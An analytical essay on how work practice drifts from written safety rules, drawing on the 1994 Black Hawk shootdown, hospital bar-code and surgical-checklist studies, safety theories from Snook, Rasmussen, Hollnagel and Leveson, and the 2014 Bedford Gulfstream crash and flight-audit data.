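The last rule, in the operations plan, required the AWACS to provide warning and control for helicopters in the zone. The first controller normally handed aircraft over to the second as they entered, but crews had stopped doing this for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues think they probably stopped because the Black Hawks usually stayed near the border for a short time, so handing them over and back seemed a waste of effort. The crews had no written guidance on helicopters and adapted what they did for other aircraft.

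Helicopter pilots reported their movements and heard a controller acknowledge them, which gave them the impression that they were being supervised. The general had the same impression when he rode along as a passenger. On 14 April the controller acknowledged that the helicopters were bound for "Lima", but he did not know which town that was and did not look it up. Investigators later asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters. The AWACS mission commander said he didn't know, and the senior director answered, "No one is responsible."

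This last habit is the clearest case of practical drift, because the crews apparently adopted it themselves. The others are less clear because the helicopter pilots had, in effect, been given a second rule, while the F-15 pilots were still working from the first. Someone in authority had approved the early entries, the general knew about the radio frequency, and the wrong code apparently came from a faulty document.

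### Snook's four stages

Snook explains how such habits form and then fail by asking two questions about an organization at any moment. The first is whether people follow the rules or do what their immediate task seems to require. The second is whether the units are, in Perrow's terms, tightly or loosely coupled.

Snook begins with the system as designed. Planners imagine the worst case, in which all units share the same airspace and depend on one another, and write rules strict enough for it. On paper, the units are tightly coupled and people follow the rules.

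The system as engineered begins when the units start operating. People still follow the rules, but the units seldom meet and are less tightly coupled than the planners assumed. The rules seem excessive because they take effort every day and the danger they were written for rarely arises.

Practical drift then produces the system as applied. Each unit drops or adapts the rules that get in the way of its work, and people act according to the task rather than the rules. Because the coupling is still loose, nothing bad happens. A Black Hawk that visits Zakhu and leaves before any fighter comes near is safe whichever controller is watching it and whatever code it sends. After a few months the adapted version is standard practice, and newcomers learn it from colleagues.

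The task force's leaders knew that practice in the zone kept moving away from what AWACS crews learned at their base in Oklahoma, so experienced staff flew with each new crew on its first mission to explain how missions were actually run. The crew on 14 April was flying together for the first time. One of its two advisers was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the back of the aircraft to nap.

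In the last stage, the system as failed, a rare event tightly couples the units again while people are still acting on local habits. On 14 April, the helicopters flew deep into the zone during the fighters' first sweep of the day. Each group now depended on the others to follow the written plan. The F-15 pilots assumed that no friendly aircraft could be ahead of them, and the helicopter pilots relied on the AWACS crew to follow their flight. The Airborne Command Element expected the F-15 pilots to ask him before they attacked. These assumptions would all have been reasonable under the original rules. People knew how their own unit had changed its routine but had little reason to suspect that the other units had changed theirs.

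No one could have learned this from the operation's good record. New World Encyclopedia reports 1,400 coalition helicopter flights in the zone over three years. By the calculation used earlier for the shuttle, 1,400 flights without a shootdown would put the risk below about 0.2% per flight at 95% confidence. But probably very few of those flights had taken helicopters far into the zone while F-15s were making their first sweep, so the record provided almost no evidence about the risk of that combination.

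Like other accounts built from a known accident, the model benefits from hindsight. It cannot be used to determine in advance when units will become tightly coupled or how much drift is too much. But it does suggest that joint exercises should expose drift between units that seldom meet. The AWACS crew had completed only one of the two simulator sessions required before deployment. Some members missed that session, and it did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft.

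### The pilots' haste

Drift helps explain why the F-15 pilots did not know about the helicopters, but it explains less well why they fired eight minutes after first detecting them. The pilots had made the identification themselves, unlike the Patriot missile crews who approved an automated one in 2003, and they had time to check it. The wingman said in hindsight, "We should have taken another pass", and the mission director told GAO that the pilots could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone.

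Both pilots had read the order to report an intercept to the Airborne Command Element. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had ignored several instructions from the officer in that post to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft. At a meeting afterward, the director of operations told the F-15 squadron's representative that this officer's decisions were final and that pilots must follow the Airspace Control Order. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the squadron, attended the meeting, though officials said the incident was well known among the fighter pilots.

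Officials blamed poor discipline and a rivalry with the F-16 squadrons, whose pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The task force commander thought involving the chain of command would have caused a delay and deprived the F-15 pilots of their chance. Owskey, an Air Force officer, made "undisciplined aggressiveness" part of his paper's subtitle.

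The accident board's senior legal adviser gave an explanation closer to Snook's. In the board's opinion, management had let operations degrade so far that reporting to the Airborne Command Element "may not have been common practice" among F-15 pilots. That may be true, but a senior officer had noticed the problem and restated the rule only days before. The pilots seem instead to have disliked the rule. Several had confronted the officer who called off the earlier attack and suggested that Airborne Command Elements were too cautious.

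But a report might not have saved the helicopters. The Airborne Command Element on 14 April already knew about the intercept and did nothing to stop it. He testified that he was considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap and did not expect the pilots to act so quickly.

### Leveson's control structure

Leveson and colleagues treat the accident as a failure of control. They first diagram who controlled whom, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the aircraft. For each level, they list the safety constraints, meaning what people at that level had to ensure. Pilots had to know which aircraft were in the zone and whether they belonged there. Commanders had to give all the units compatible procedures and check that local habits had not become unsafe. Leveson and colleagues then look for missing or wrong commands and the reasons for them, such as a false picture of the situation, confusion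 over who was in charge, or poor feedback.

Several causes of the shootdown did not involve breaking a rule, and following the written plan perfectly would not have fixed them. The F-15 pilots had trained on photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, although they would see them from above. None of the photographs showed the wing-mounted fuel tanks that made the helicopters look like Hinds. The Army and the Air Force had modernized their radios at different times, which left them with largely incompatible equipment. After the mission changed in September 1991, the task force abolished the post responsible for coordination between the Army's centre at Zakhu and the air component, and did not replace it.

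Leveson and colleagues also dispute part of Snook's account, and Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, calls his causal analysis "hopeless". Snook attributed the failure to hand the helicopters over to a broken computer terminal, which had interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews did not hand helicopters over even when both controllers sat side by side in their usual seats. This correction strengthens the case for practical drift, because it makes an established habit more important than a fault that happened to occur that morning.

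The control analysis explains the timing less well. Most of the flaws it identifies had existed for months or years, and the operation had run for over three years without an accident. Snook's model explains the delay, because flaws in coordination do no harm until the units need to coordinate. It also explains why capable people kept adding to those flaws. Leveson and colleagues accept much of this, and describe the AWACS crews' practice as one that appeared safe until the helicopters stayed longer and flew further than usual. But their method produces a long list of failures without showing which ones an observer in 1993 should have worried about. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, and in a list that long one can always find a control that would have prevented the accident.

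The first corrections suggest that commanders saw the shootdown as a coordination problem. Within 24 hours they had added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule, defined the AWACS crew's responsibilities more precisely and modified the rules of engagement. Later they assigned an F-15 pilot to the task force staff, which the general had requested several times before the shootdown. These changes mostly gave people information or guidance they had lacked. Telling everyone to return to the 1991 plan would not have changed the F-15 pilots' photographs or the helicopters' radios.

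### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Friendly fire can happen without drift. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The jet's crew ejected and survived.

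The Navy's investigators blamed a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier strike group, of "forceful backup" on board and of cohesion across the group, according to Janes. They also found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. None of these findings describes a crew routine that had moved away from a written procedure, so the case is not further evidence for practical drift. It most resembles the 1994 shootdown in that people who depended on one another had hardly worked together. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the cruiser had operated with the strike group for seven days out of 45.

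## Hospital checks: efficiency against thoroughness

Hospitals provide better evidence than accident investigations of how often practice departs from written rules, because staff repeat the same checks many times a day and researchers can count them whether or not anyone is harmed. Two of the most studied checks are bar-code scanning of medicines and the surgical safety checklist. For both, recorded compliance is much higher than actual compliance.

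### A copied wristband

On wards with bar-code scanning, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging before giving a dose, and the software warns of a mismatch. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes to computer carts, or loaded a cart with several patients' pre-scanned drugs. The causes included missing or unreadable bar codes, and wristbands that a nurse could not reach without waking the patient.

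The team also analysed nearly 308,000 drug administrations at five hospitals. According to *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* in Today's Hospitalist, nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of the patients charted and 10.3% of the medications. These rates exclude workarounds that do not trigger an alert. For example, a nurse who scans a copy of a wristband gets a valid match, so the log contains nothing unusual.

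In an interview quoted in *medication errors linked to hospital technology flaws*, Koppel described why a nurse might copy a patient's bar code. The patient needs a drug that has to stay cold, and the refrigerator is two floors away and down a long hallway. The nurse won't wheel an 87-year-old that far to scan her wristband, so the nurse takes a copy of the bar code instead. The nurse also gets refrigerated drugs for two other patients on the same trip.

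So far the nurse has solved a real problem, and all three patients get their medicine sooner. The nurse will face the same walk to the refrigerator tomorrow, so it makes sense to keep the copies. Once they are on the cart, they also save time with drugs that never needed refrigeration. The bar codes that Koppel and colleagues found on computer carts may have got there this way. But the scan now confirms only that the drug matches a copied bar code. When the nurse comes back with three drugs for three patients, the software no longer checks that each patient receives the right one, which was the purpose of scanning the wristband.

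*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes workarounds as "temporary", but a workaround lasts as long as its cause, and many of these causes are permanent features of a building or piece of equipment.

The problem persisted thirteen years after Koppel's study. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) reports a Norwegian study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give 884 medications to 213 patients on two wards. They saw departures from the scanning policy in more than half of observations. This is far above Koppel's 10.3%, but the two figures measure different things, since the Norwegian observers could count departures that an override log would miss. The nurses probably departed from the policy for familiar reasons. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*,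 a review of interview and observation studies, found that staff mostly described scanning as slowing them down, though some said it saved time compared with paper. Koppel and colleagues recommended that hospitals redesign their protocols to make following the policy easier than departing from it.

### Ticks on the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team should pause before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, and go through its items aloud so that everyone hears the answers.

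At a Copenhagen hospital, a recording system in one operating theatre let researchers compare the checklist record with what the team had said, much as flight recorders have exposed checks that pilots skipped. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, reviewed video of 45 gynaecological operations. The hospital's version of the list had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. On average, the records showed 89% of the items as complete. On the video, staff had spoken 47% of them aloud at the right time. Some items differed much more than others:

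| Checklist item | Operations where the record had a tick | Operations where staff said it at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the procedure, before the incision | 45 | 45 |
| Surgeon's expected critical events | 41 | 31 |
| Anaesthetist's expected critical events | 40 | 10 |
| Introducing the team | 43 | 3 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 31 | 2 |
| Sterile surgical field | 40 | 0 |

Staff did more checks than the 47% figure reflects, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud. The video showed staff checking the anaesthesia machine and the oxygen monitor without mentioning it, and a sterile field may well have been sterile even if nobody said so. But introductions cannot be made silently, and a silent check does not inform the rest of the team, which was part of the checklist's purpose.

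The pattern of ticks was also suspicious. In 31 of the records, nurses had ticked nearly every item for the first pause, while in the other 14 they had left several of the same items blank. Antibiotics, blood loss and the risk of aspiration, for instance, were ticked in all of the 31 and none of the 14. If nurses had ticked each item as the team discussed it, the records would presumably have been more mixed. They may have ticked the list in a block, either because they assumed that colleagues had covered everything or because the software required an answer.

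The study covered a single theatre, and its staff had agreed to be recorded, so they were probably not behaving worse than usual. Interviews suggest that the problem is wider. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, spoke to 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and concluded that teams reviewed the checklist inconsistently and that records of its completion were often inaccurate.

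Inaccurate records make it harder to tell whether the checklist saves lives. Haynes and colleagues reported lower rates of death and complications in an international study in 2009, and Shrestha and Medhasi (2026), in *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, refer to studies in which mortality fell by half. David Urbach and colleagues later compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in Ontario for three months before and three months after they adopted the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in 98% of operations, but Urbach's team found no effect on deaths or complications.

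Møller and colleagues summarize the objections to the Ontario study. The hospitals themselves reported the 98% figure. The health ministry had ordered them to use the checklist, most adopted the WHO version unchanged, and staff received educational material but no formal training. Three months may also have been too short. If Ontario's records were like Copenhagen's, surgical teams skipped much of the checklist for many patients in the "after" group.

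These objections explain how a useful checklist could have had no measurable effect in Ontario, but they are not evidence that it is useful. Hospitals that take up a new practice early may be better at it than hospitals acting on an order, and in a comparison over time, other improvements can be mistaken for effects of the checklist. Møller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which better use of the checklist was associated with better outcomes, but a well-run team might be good at both surgery and checklists. The Ontario result is probably a fair estimate of the effect of ordering hospitals to use the checklist without training their staff. Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018) likewise note in *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* that many reports have found poor use of the checklist and limited improvements for patients.

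### Hollnagel's trade-off

Nurses who copy wristbands and tick lists in a block are saving time, which Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) treats as a normal part of all work. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) says that people and organizations always trade the resources they spend on preparing an activity against those they spend on doing it. Thoroughness means making sure beforehand that the conditions are right and the action will have the intended effect, while efficiency means reaching the goal with as little time and effort as possible. Both take time from the same shift. A nurse who checks every dose with perfect care will give the last patients their doses late, which is also a medication error.

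People seldom weigh this up afresh for each task. They use working rules, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* lists some that Hollnagel collected. Put in other words, they include:

- It looks all right.
- This is usually fine, so nobody needs to check.
- I have done this countless times.
- Someone else has already checked it.
- Someone else will check it later.

The nurse in the English study was using a rule of this kind when reasoning that a dose was right because it had been right for three shifts. Such rules last because they are nearly always correct. If one dose in 200 is wrong, a nurse who skips the check will be right 199 times out of 200, and the one wrong dose may cause no obvious harm. On the day something goes wrong, the nurse has done the same thing as on every other day. Hollnagel therefore rejects the assumption that successes and failures have different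 origins.

The two rules about someone else are riskier than the rest, because two people can use them on each other. Suppose a careful check catches 90% of wrong doses. Two careful, independent checks would miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if a nurse expects her colleague to catch nine errors out of ten, she can expect her own check to prevent only a tenth as many errors as it would if she worked alone, though it takes just as long. It is reasonable for her to hurry, and for her colleague to do the same. If each now catches only half of the errors, together they miss 25%, two and a half times as many as one careful nurse would miss alone. In the worst case, each relies completely on the other and nobody checks the dose, though both may still sign in good faith.

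These numbers are invented, but a real case shows how a task can be missed when responsibility for it is unclear. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a patient who did not get a drug that a new kind of operation required. The nurse had never given this drug before similar operations, and nobody had told her it was now her job. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not specify who should give it. Everyone thought someone else was doing so. The drug had already been missed in two earlier cases when someone investigated with Leveson's methods. Nobody was trying to save effort, so urging staff to be more thorough would not have helped; they needed to know whose task it was.

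ETTO's weakness as an explanation is that it fits almost anything. Every action takes some time and care, so after an accident one can always say that people traded too much care for speed. The principle does not predict which check staff will drop or how far practice will drift.

### Rasmussen's unseen boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, had proposed a model that at least predicts the direction of drift. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work.

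Instructions never settle every detail, so people try different ways of working as conditions change. Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random motion of gas molecules, but the pressures on the work are not random. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for the method that takes the least effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures are likely to move the work towards the boundary of safe operation.

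People get plenty of warning about the other two boundaries, because managers see the accounts every month and nurses know when they are exhausted. The safety boundary is harder to see, partly because designers usually give a hazardous process several layers of defence, so dropping one has no visible effect. How close one person's shortcut comes to causing an accident then depends on which defences other people have dropped. Rasmussen expects such defences to decay over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

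His main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about harbours, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew routines. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to run one part of the operation economically, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. He thought that if one of the immediate causes had been absent, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

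This model casts doubt on some obvious remedies. If managers add a safety margin, people may adapt and use it up, as Rasmussen thought drivers did with anti-lock brakes. A safety campaign counters the pressure for efficiency only while it lasts. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, which he argued may be safer than demanding a large margin that will erode unpredictably.

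Leveson writes that American hospitals have moved more complex procedures to outpatient units, where care is cheaper. To offset the risk, hospitals introduced staffing ratios, pauses before procedures, checklists and cross-checks. These safeguards all add cost or delay, and she reports that doctors and nurses often waive them to keep patients moving.

Rasmussen drew much of his evidence from court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so he too was working backwards from known accidents. The hospital studies help with this problem because they found workarounds on ordinary wards. But each study describes practice in a single period, so it can't show whether practice moved towards a boundary over time. A gap between rule and practice may not result from drift. Some of the Norwegian nurses may never have followed the scanning policy, and a surgical team that received a checklist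 without training may have ticked all the items at once from the first week.

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, used Rasmussen's model to explain why practice so often settles outside the rules. In his account, a violation becomes stable when it both saves staff effort and lets managers get more work done. Managers then tolerate it as long as it stays within unwritten limits that everyone understands. People who work this way every day no longer think of it as a violation. The copied bar codes seem to fit this description, since any supervisor who walks through the ward can see a cart covered in them. If Amalberti is right, an order to stop will have little effect while managers still depend on the time the violation saves.

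### Is adaptation a hazard or a resource?

Hollnagel goes further, arguing that adjustments like these are also why work usually succeeds. He contrasts "Safety-I", in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, with "Safety-II", in which it means that as many things as possible go right. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, takes a similar view. *Safety II professionals*, a paper he wrote with Provan, Woods and colleagues, contrasts safety through centralized control with safety through "guided adaptability". Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) argues that no design is ever complete, so workers have to fill the gaps, and that investigators tend to notice this only when it has contributed to an accident. On this view, enforcing a rule strictly can do harm, because it also suppresses the adjustments that were preventing accidents.

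The refrigerated drug example supports this side, because some patients would wait for their medicine if the hospital enforced the wristband rule and changed nothing else. Rasmussen reports that even in nuclear control rooms, where procedures are unusually strict, operators modify their instructions, and that their violations seem "quite rational" given the workload and timing. Nurses can also feel that good care requires a workaround. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes an "inevitable tension" in using workarounds to be a "good nurse".

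Hollnagel does not want to abolish rules. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's review of his book on Safety-II, he presents Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary and does not claim that Safety-I practices are holding back progress.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose analysis of the Black Hawk shootdown disputed part of Snook's account, thinks the contrast is false. In *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), she says that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Hollnagel describes it as reacting to accidents, but hospitals sterilize instruments without waiting for an outbreak. In her 2026 paper, she adds that "things going right" is too vague a goal. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota while polluting the surrounding area. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, also criticizes Safety-II, treating it as one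 of several names for the same movement.

Leveson's objection to learning from success matters more for the hospital cases. She points out that people usually find Rasmussen's boundary only by crossing it, and sometimes not even then. If nurses skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that the step is unnecessary, whether or not it is. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in how they worked led to a massive overdose, and studying the earlier successful treatments would not have revealed the danger.

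She also thinks that constraining people is sometimes justified. Airlines require pilots to lock the cockpit door. In the Germanwings crash this rule helped a suicidal copilot keep the captain out, but she still supports it because attacks from the cabin are the more likely threat. Where possible, she would rather remove the hazard than rely on rules or adaptation. For example, if the tubes for oxygen, food and drugs have connectors that do not fit one another, nobody has to remember to check which is which.

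The two sides disagree less about adaptation than they seem to. Surfing Complexity attributes to Leveson the view that depending on human adaptation is dangerous in itself, but her 2026 paper is less strict. She writes that engineers keep people in systems because people can adapt, and count on operators not to follow a procedure blindly when it is unsafe. But operators can do this only if they learn of a problem in time and have some means of acting on it. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, leaving them without instruments or the ability to act.

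She even gives evidence that enforcement can backfire. When some industries rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents, reports of minor incidents fell because people hid them, and serious accidents increased. She says employees rewarded for strict compliance may obey the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. The Copenhagen checklist records could be an example.

Work-to-rule strikes seem to support Hollnagel and Dekker, though they may not settle the matter. Employees follow every written rule exactly, which slows the work enough to put pressure on the employer. Rasmussen cites strikes by civil servants to support his claim that people practically never follow rules to the letter. If written rules described the work adequately, following them would not disrupt it.

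Work-to-rule strikes show that organizations depend on departures from their own rules to maintain output, but a slower service might be a safer one. Strikers also want to cause disruption, which gives them a reason to choose the most obstructive reading of each rule. Because they apply all the rules at once, the strikes provide little evidence about any particular rule. A hospital where nurses followed every policy to the letter might stop functioning because of the paperwork, and its wristband scans could still be worth doing. Leveson could accept the result as proof that somebody designed the rules badly.

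For each departure, it seems more useful to ask whether the people who make it would find out if it were a mistake. A nurse who dilutes an injection to make it easier to give can see whether that worked. A nurse who scans a copy of a patient's wristband sees that the patient got a drug on time, but might not learn for years that the copies make a mix-up more likely, because mix-ups are rare. Adaptation deserves more trust in the first case than in the second, where things usually go well whether or not the check matters.

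Some departures from procedure are still hard to judge. In the Copenhagen theatre, staff counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they closed the wound. An early count may fit the team's workflow, and it stays correct unless someone uses another sponge afterwards. The surgical team cannot tell from a run of uneventful operations whether this is a sensible adjustment or a hazard, so they would have to check what goes into the patient between the count and the last stitch.

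## The Bedford jet crash: a required check that crews skipped

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the flight controls locked, after skipping a check that would have revealed the problem. Recorded data showed that the two pilots had skipped all or part of this check before almost every flight for nine months. The crash prompted the industry to count how often other crews skipped the check, so in this case there are figures for flights that ended safely.

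### The locked controls

The G-IV has a gust lock, which holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still so that wind cannot damage them while the aircraft is parked. Pilots should release it with a red handle before they start the engines. Afterwards, one of them should check the flight controls by moving each as far as it will go in both directions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the crew had done neither. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the 11 minutes between the passengers boarding and the aircraft reaching the runway.

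The throttles then stopped at about half their usual range. The pilot flying engaged the autothrottle, which pushed them a little further, and continued the takeoff. When he tried to lift the nose, he could not move the control yoke. He said seven times in 13 seconds that the lock was on, and the other pilot never answered. They began braking about ten seconds after his first remark but did not cut the power for another four. The NTSB calculated that they could have stopped on the pavement if they had done both within about 11 seconds of that remark.

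They probably lost some of that time trying a workaround. One of them pulled a handle that cuts hydraulic pressure to the controls. A contract pilot told investigators that some G-IV pilots did this when they had forgotten to release the gust lock, because it let them release it without shutting down the engines. The workaround works when the aircraft is parked or taxiing slowly, but at 150 knots the air pressed on the elevators so hard that a pilot would have had to push the lock handle with about 189 pounds of force. The existence of this workaround suggests that crews sometimes forgot the lock and usually noticed before takeoff.

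The aircraft had another defence, a mechanical link that should have stopped the throttle levers at 6 degrees while the lock was on. On nine other G-IVs that investigators tested, the levers moved between 18 and 24 degrees. Gulfstream had relied on a review of engineering drawings, without a test, to show that the design met the regulations, and the Federal Aviation Administration had accepted this. When the NTSB asked how the system warned pilots, Gulfstream said in part that the controls would not move during the required check. The manufacturer was therefore counting on a check that this crew hardly ever did.

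### How two experienced pilots lost the step

The jet's recorder copied flight data to a removable memory card, which held the crew's last 176 takeoffs, going back to August 2013. For the 175 takeoffs before the crash, the pilots had done two complete checks and 16 partial ones, in which they fully moved only one or two of the three sets of controls. They had not fully moved any set before the other 157. The NTSB concluded that the crew skipped the check habitually and intentionally.

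The pilots habitually skipped the check despite their experience. They had about 18,500 and 11,250 flying hours, and both had flown this jet for seven years. Each passed a simulator course in September 2013, when data on the card show they were already skipping the check on ordinary flights. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, pointed out in a statement attached to the report that neither could have passed the course without doing the check.

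A contract pilot who had flown with the junior pilot several years earlier remembered him doing a complete check before every flight, though without reading from the checklist. If this is right, the practice did change over time, which the hospital studies could not establish. The evidence is only one person's memory of two or three flights, and the junior pilot may have been more careful with a stranger beside him.

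The NTSB calls its explanation "procedural drift", a term it takes from Dekker, and part of that explanation is that pilots are more careful around colleagues they don't know. Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding anything wrong may come to think it matters less and put their effort elsewhere, which would fit Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. At a large airline, a pilot who dropped the step would soon be flying with a new colleague who expected it. The Bedford pilots had flown together for 85% of the jet's hours in 2013 and all of them in 2014, so their habits could change together with nobody else there to notice. Under the company's manual, pilots had to use checklists and could be dismissed for wilful disregard of procedures, but the chief pilot, who had to enforce this, was one of the two.

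The NTSB acknowledged that it had little hard evidence about the pilots' motives. Its account fits the recorded data, but so would a simpler one in which one pilot decided the check was pointless and the other went along.

### What the safety audits recorded

The operator, SK Travel, had passed voluntary audits against an industry code of practice in 2010 and 2012 and was preparing for a third. The 2012 auditor wrote that "best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program" and praised the operations manual.

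This auditor did not observe a flight because none was scheduled during the audit. The auditor confirmed that the company's checklists matched the manufacturer's and accepted annual simulator tests as proof that the pilots used them. This evidence showed what the company required and what the pilots could do in a simulator, but not what they did on ordinary flights.

Watching a flight might not have helped much. The NTSB thought that an observer could still have missed the extent of the problem, and two pilots who did the check for a simulator instructor would presumably have done it for an auditor. The auditor may also have been right at the time, since the recorded takeoffs begin more than a year after the 2012 audit and nobody knows when the pilots started skipping the check. By 2014 the memory card held much better evidence, but the company had no program for analysing it.

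### How often other crews skipped the check

The NTSB found no data on how often other business crews did the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. The team counted a check as complete only if every required control surface moved fully in both directions, allowing for the accuracy of the sensors.

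| | Complete check | Partial check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedford crew, 175 takeoffs before the crash | 1.1% | 9.1% | 89.7% |
| NBAA sample, 143,756 flights | 82.3% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable, because the NBAA also counted spoilers on aircraft that have them, but the difference is very large. Compared with this sample, the Bedford pilots were clearly outliers, although the NTSB had suggested they might not be.

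However, the figures come from operators that had a program for monitoring flight data, and only about 1% of business operators had one. SK Travel did not, and crews at other operators without such a program may also have skipped the check more often than the sample suggests.

The totals also don't show whether crews skipped the check habitually or forgot it occasionally. The average aircraft in the sample made about 379 flights, so eight aircraft whose crews never did the check could account for all 2,923 flights without one. The same number could result if every crew forgot the check about once in 50 flights, which would not be drift. Some of the partial checks may reflect unclear instructions, since NBAA found that manufacturers describe the check differently.

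The overall rate of incomplete and missing checks also showed no lasting trend over the three years. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.8% before the crash and 1.5% after it, with a low of 0.9% in October 2014, but it had risen to 2.0% by December 2015. The share with a partial check did not change significantly. Some crews seem to have done the check for a while because they heard about the seven deaths, a temporary effect much like the one Rasmussen expected from safety campaigns.

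### How rarely a skipped check does harm

NBAA reports no accident on any of the 2,923 flights without a check. If there was none, the risk of a crash on such a flight is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation used earlier for the shuttle. The true risk is probably much lower, because skipping the check does harm only if the controls are locked or jammed on that flight and the crew does not discover it in some other way.

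Suppose that a crew forgets to release the gust lock once in 5,000 flights (an invented rate) and that only the check would reveal the mistake. The Bedford pilots made about 230 takeoffs a year, so at that rate they could have expected to skip the check for more than 20 years before it mattered.

The NBAA's figures suggest that departing from a procedure usually does no harm, even when the procedure is sound. They do not show how much safer the check makes a flight, because measuring that would require enough accidents to compare flights with and without the check. They also leave out near-misses, such as a crew that discovers on the runway that the gust lock is still engaged and stops in time.

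### Recorders and observers

Airlines had been looking for this sort of gap for years, partly by analysing flight recorder data. Once someone has defined a complete control check, software can search every flight for it, using the recorded movement of the controls rather than pilots' reports or ticks on a form. But a recorder can detect only what leaves a physical trace, so it cannot show whether the pilots read a checklist aloud. *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) also points out that such data show what happened but not why.

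The other method is the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on regularly scheduled flights. It grew out of a 1994 project at Delta Air Lines, whose managers wanted to know whether pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, worried that pilots would "fake good performance" if they thought the observer was testing them (*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, 2003).

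Most of the method's rules are there to prevent this. Crews can refuse an observer, and many refusals are a reason to suspend the project. Observers, most of whom are pilots from the same airline, record no names, dates or flight numbers. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results for discipline. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot disciplined as a result of more than 2,200 observed flights.

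*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers had watched more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines and recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of them. Common examples were leaving out altitude callouts and doing a checklist from memory. Some crews discussed breaking a procedure in front of the observer, which suggests that they trusted the promise of no punishment or saw nothing wrong in what they were doing. The true rate is probably higher than 49%, since at least some pilots must have behaved better than usual while being watched.

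These departures were also associated with other mistakes. Crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no intentional departure, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more. All three groups faced about the same number of outside threats, such as bad weather, so harder conditions do not seem to explain the difference. But careless crews might both skip procedures and make more mistakes, without one causing the other. The coding may also add to the difference. Observers cannot know pilots' intentions, so they count the same error repeated several times as one intentional departure, and merely forgetful crews are more likely to repeat errors.

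Observers also found that about 4% of flights had an unstable approach, for instance one that was too fast or descending too steeply close to the ground. According to Werfelman, 87% of these continued to an uneventful landing, and another 10% landed long, short or well off the centreline. Only 3% broke off the approach, which is what most airlines require. Nearly all pilots continued, even though about one in ten of those who did had a poor landing. This is much more feedback than the Bedford pilots ever got from skipping their check.

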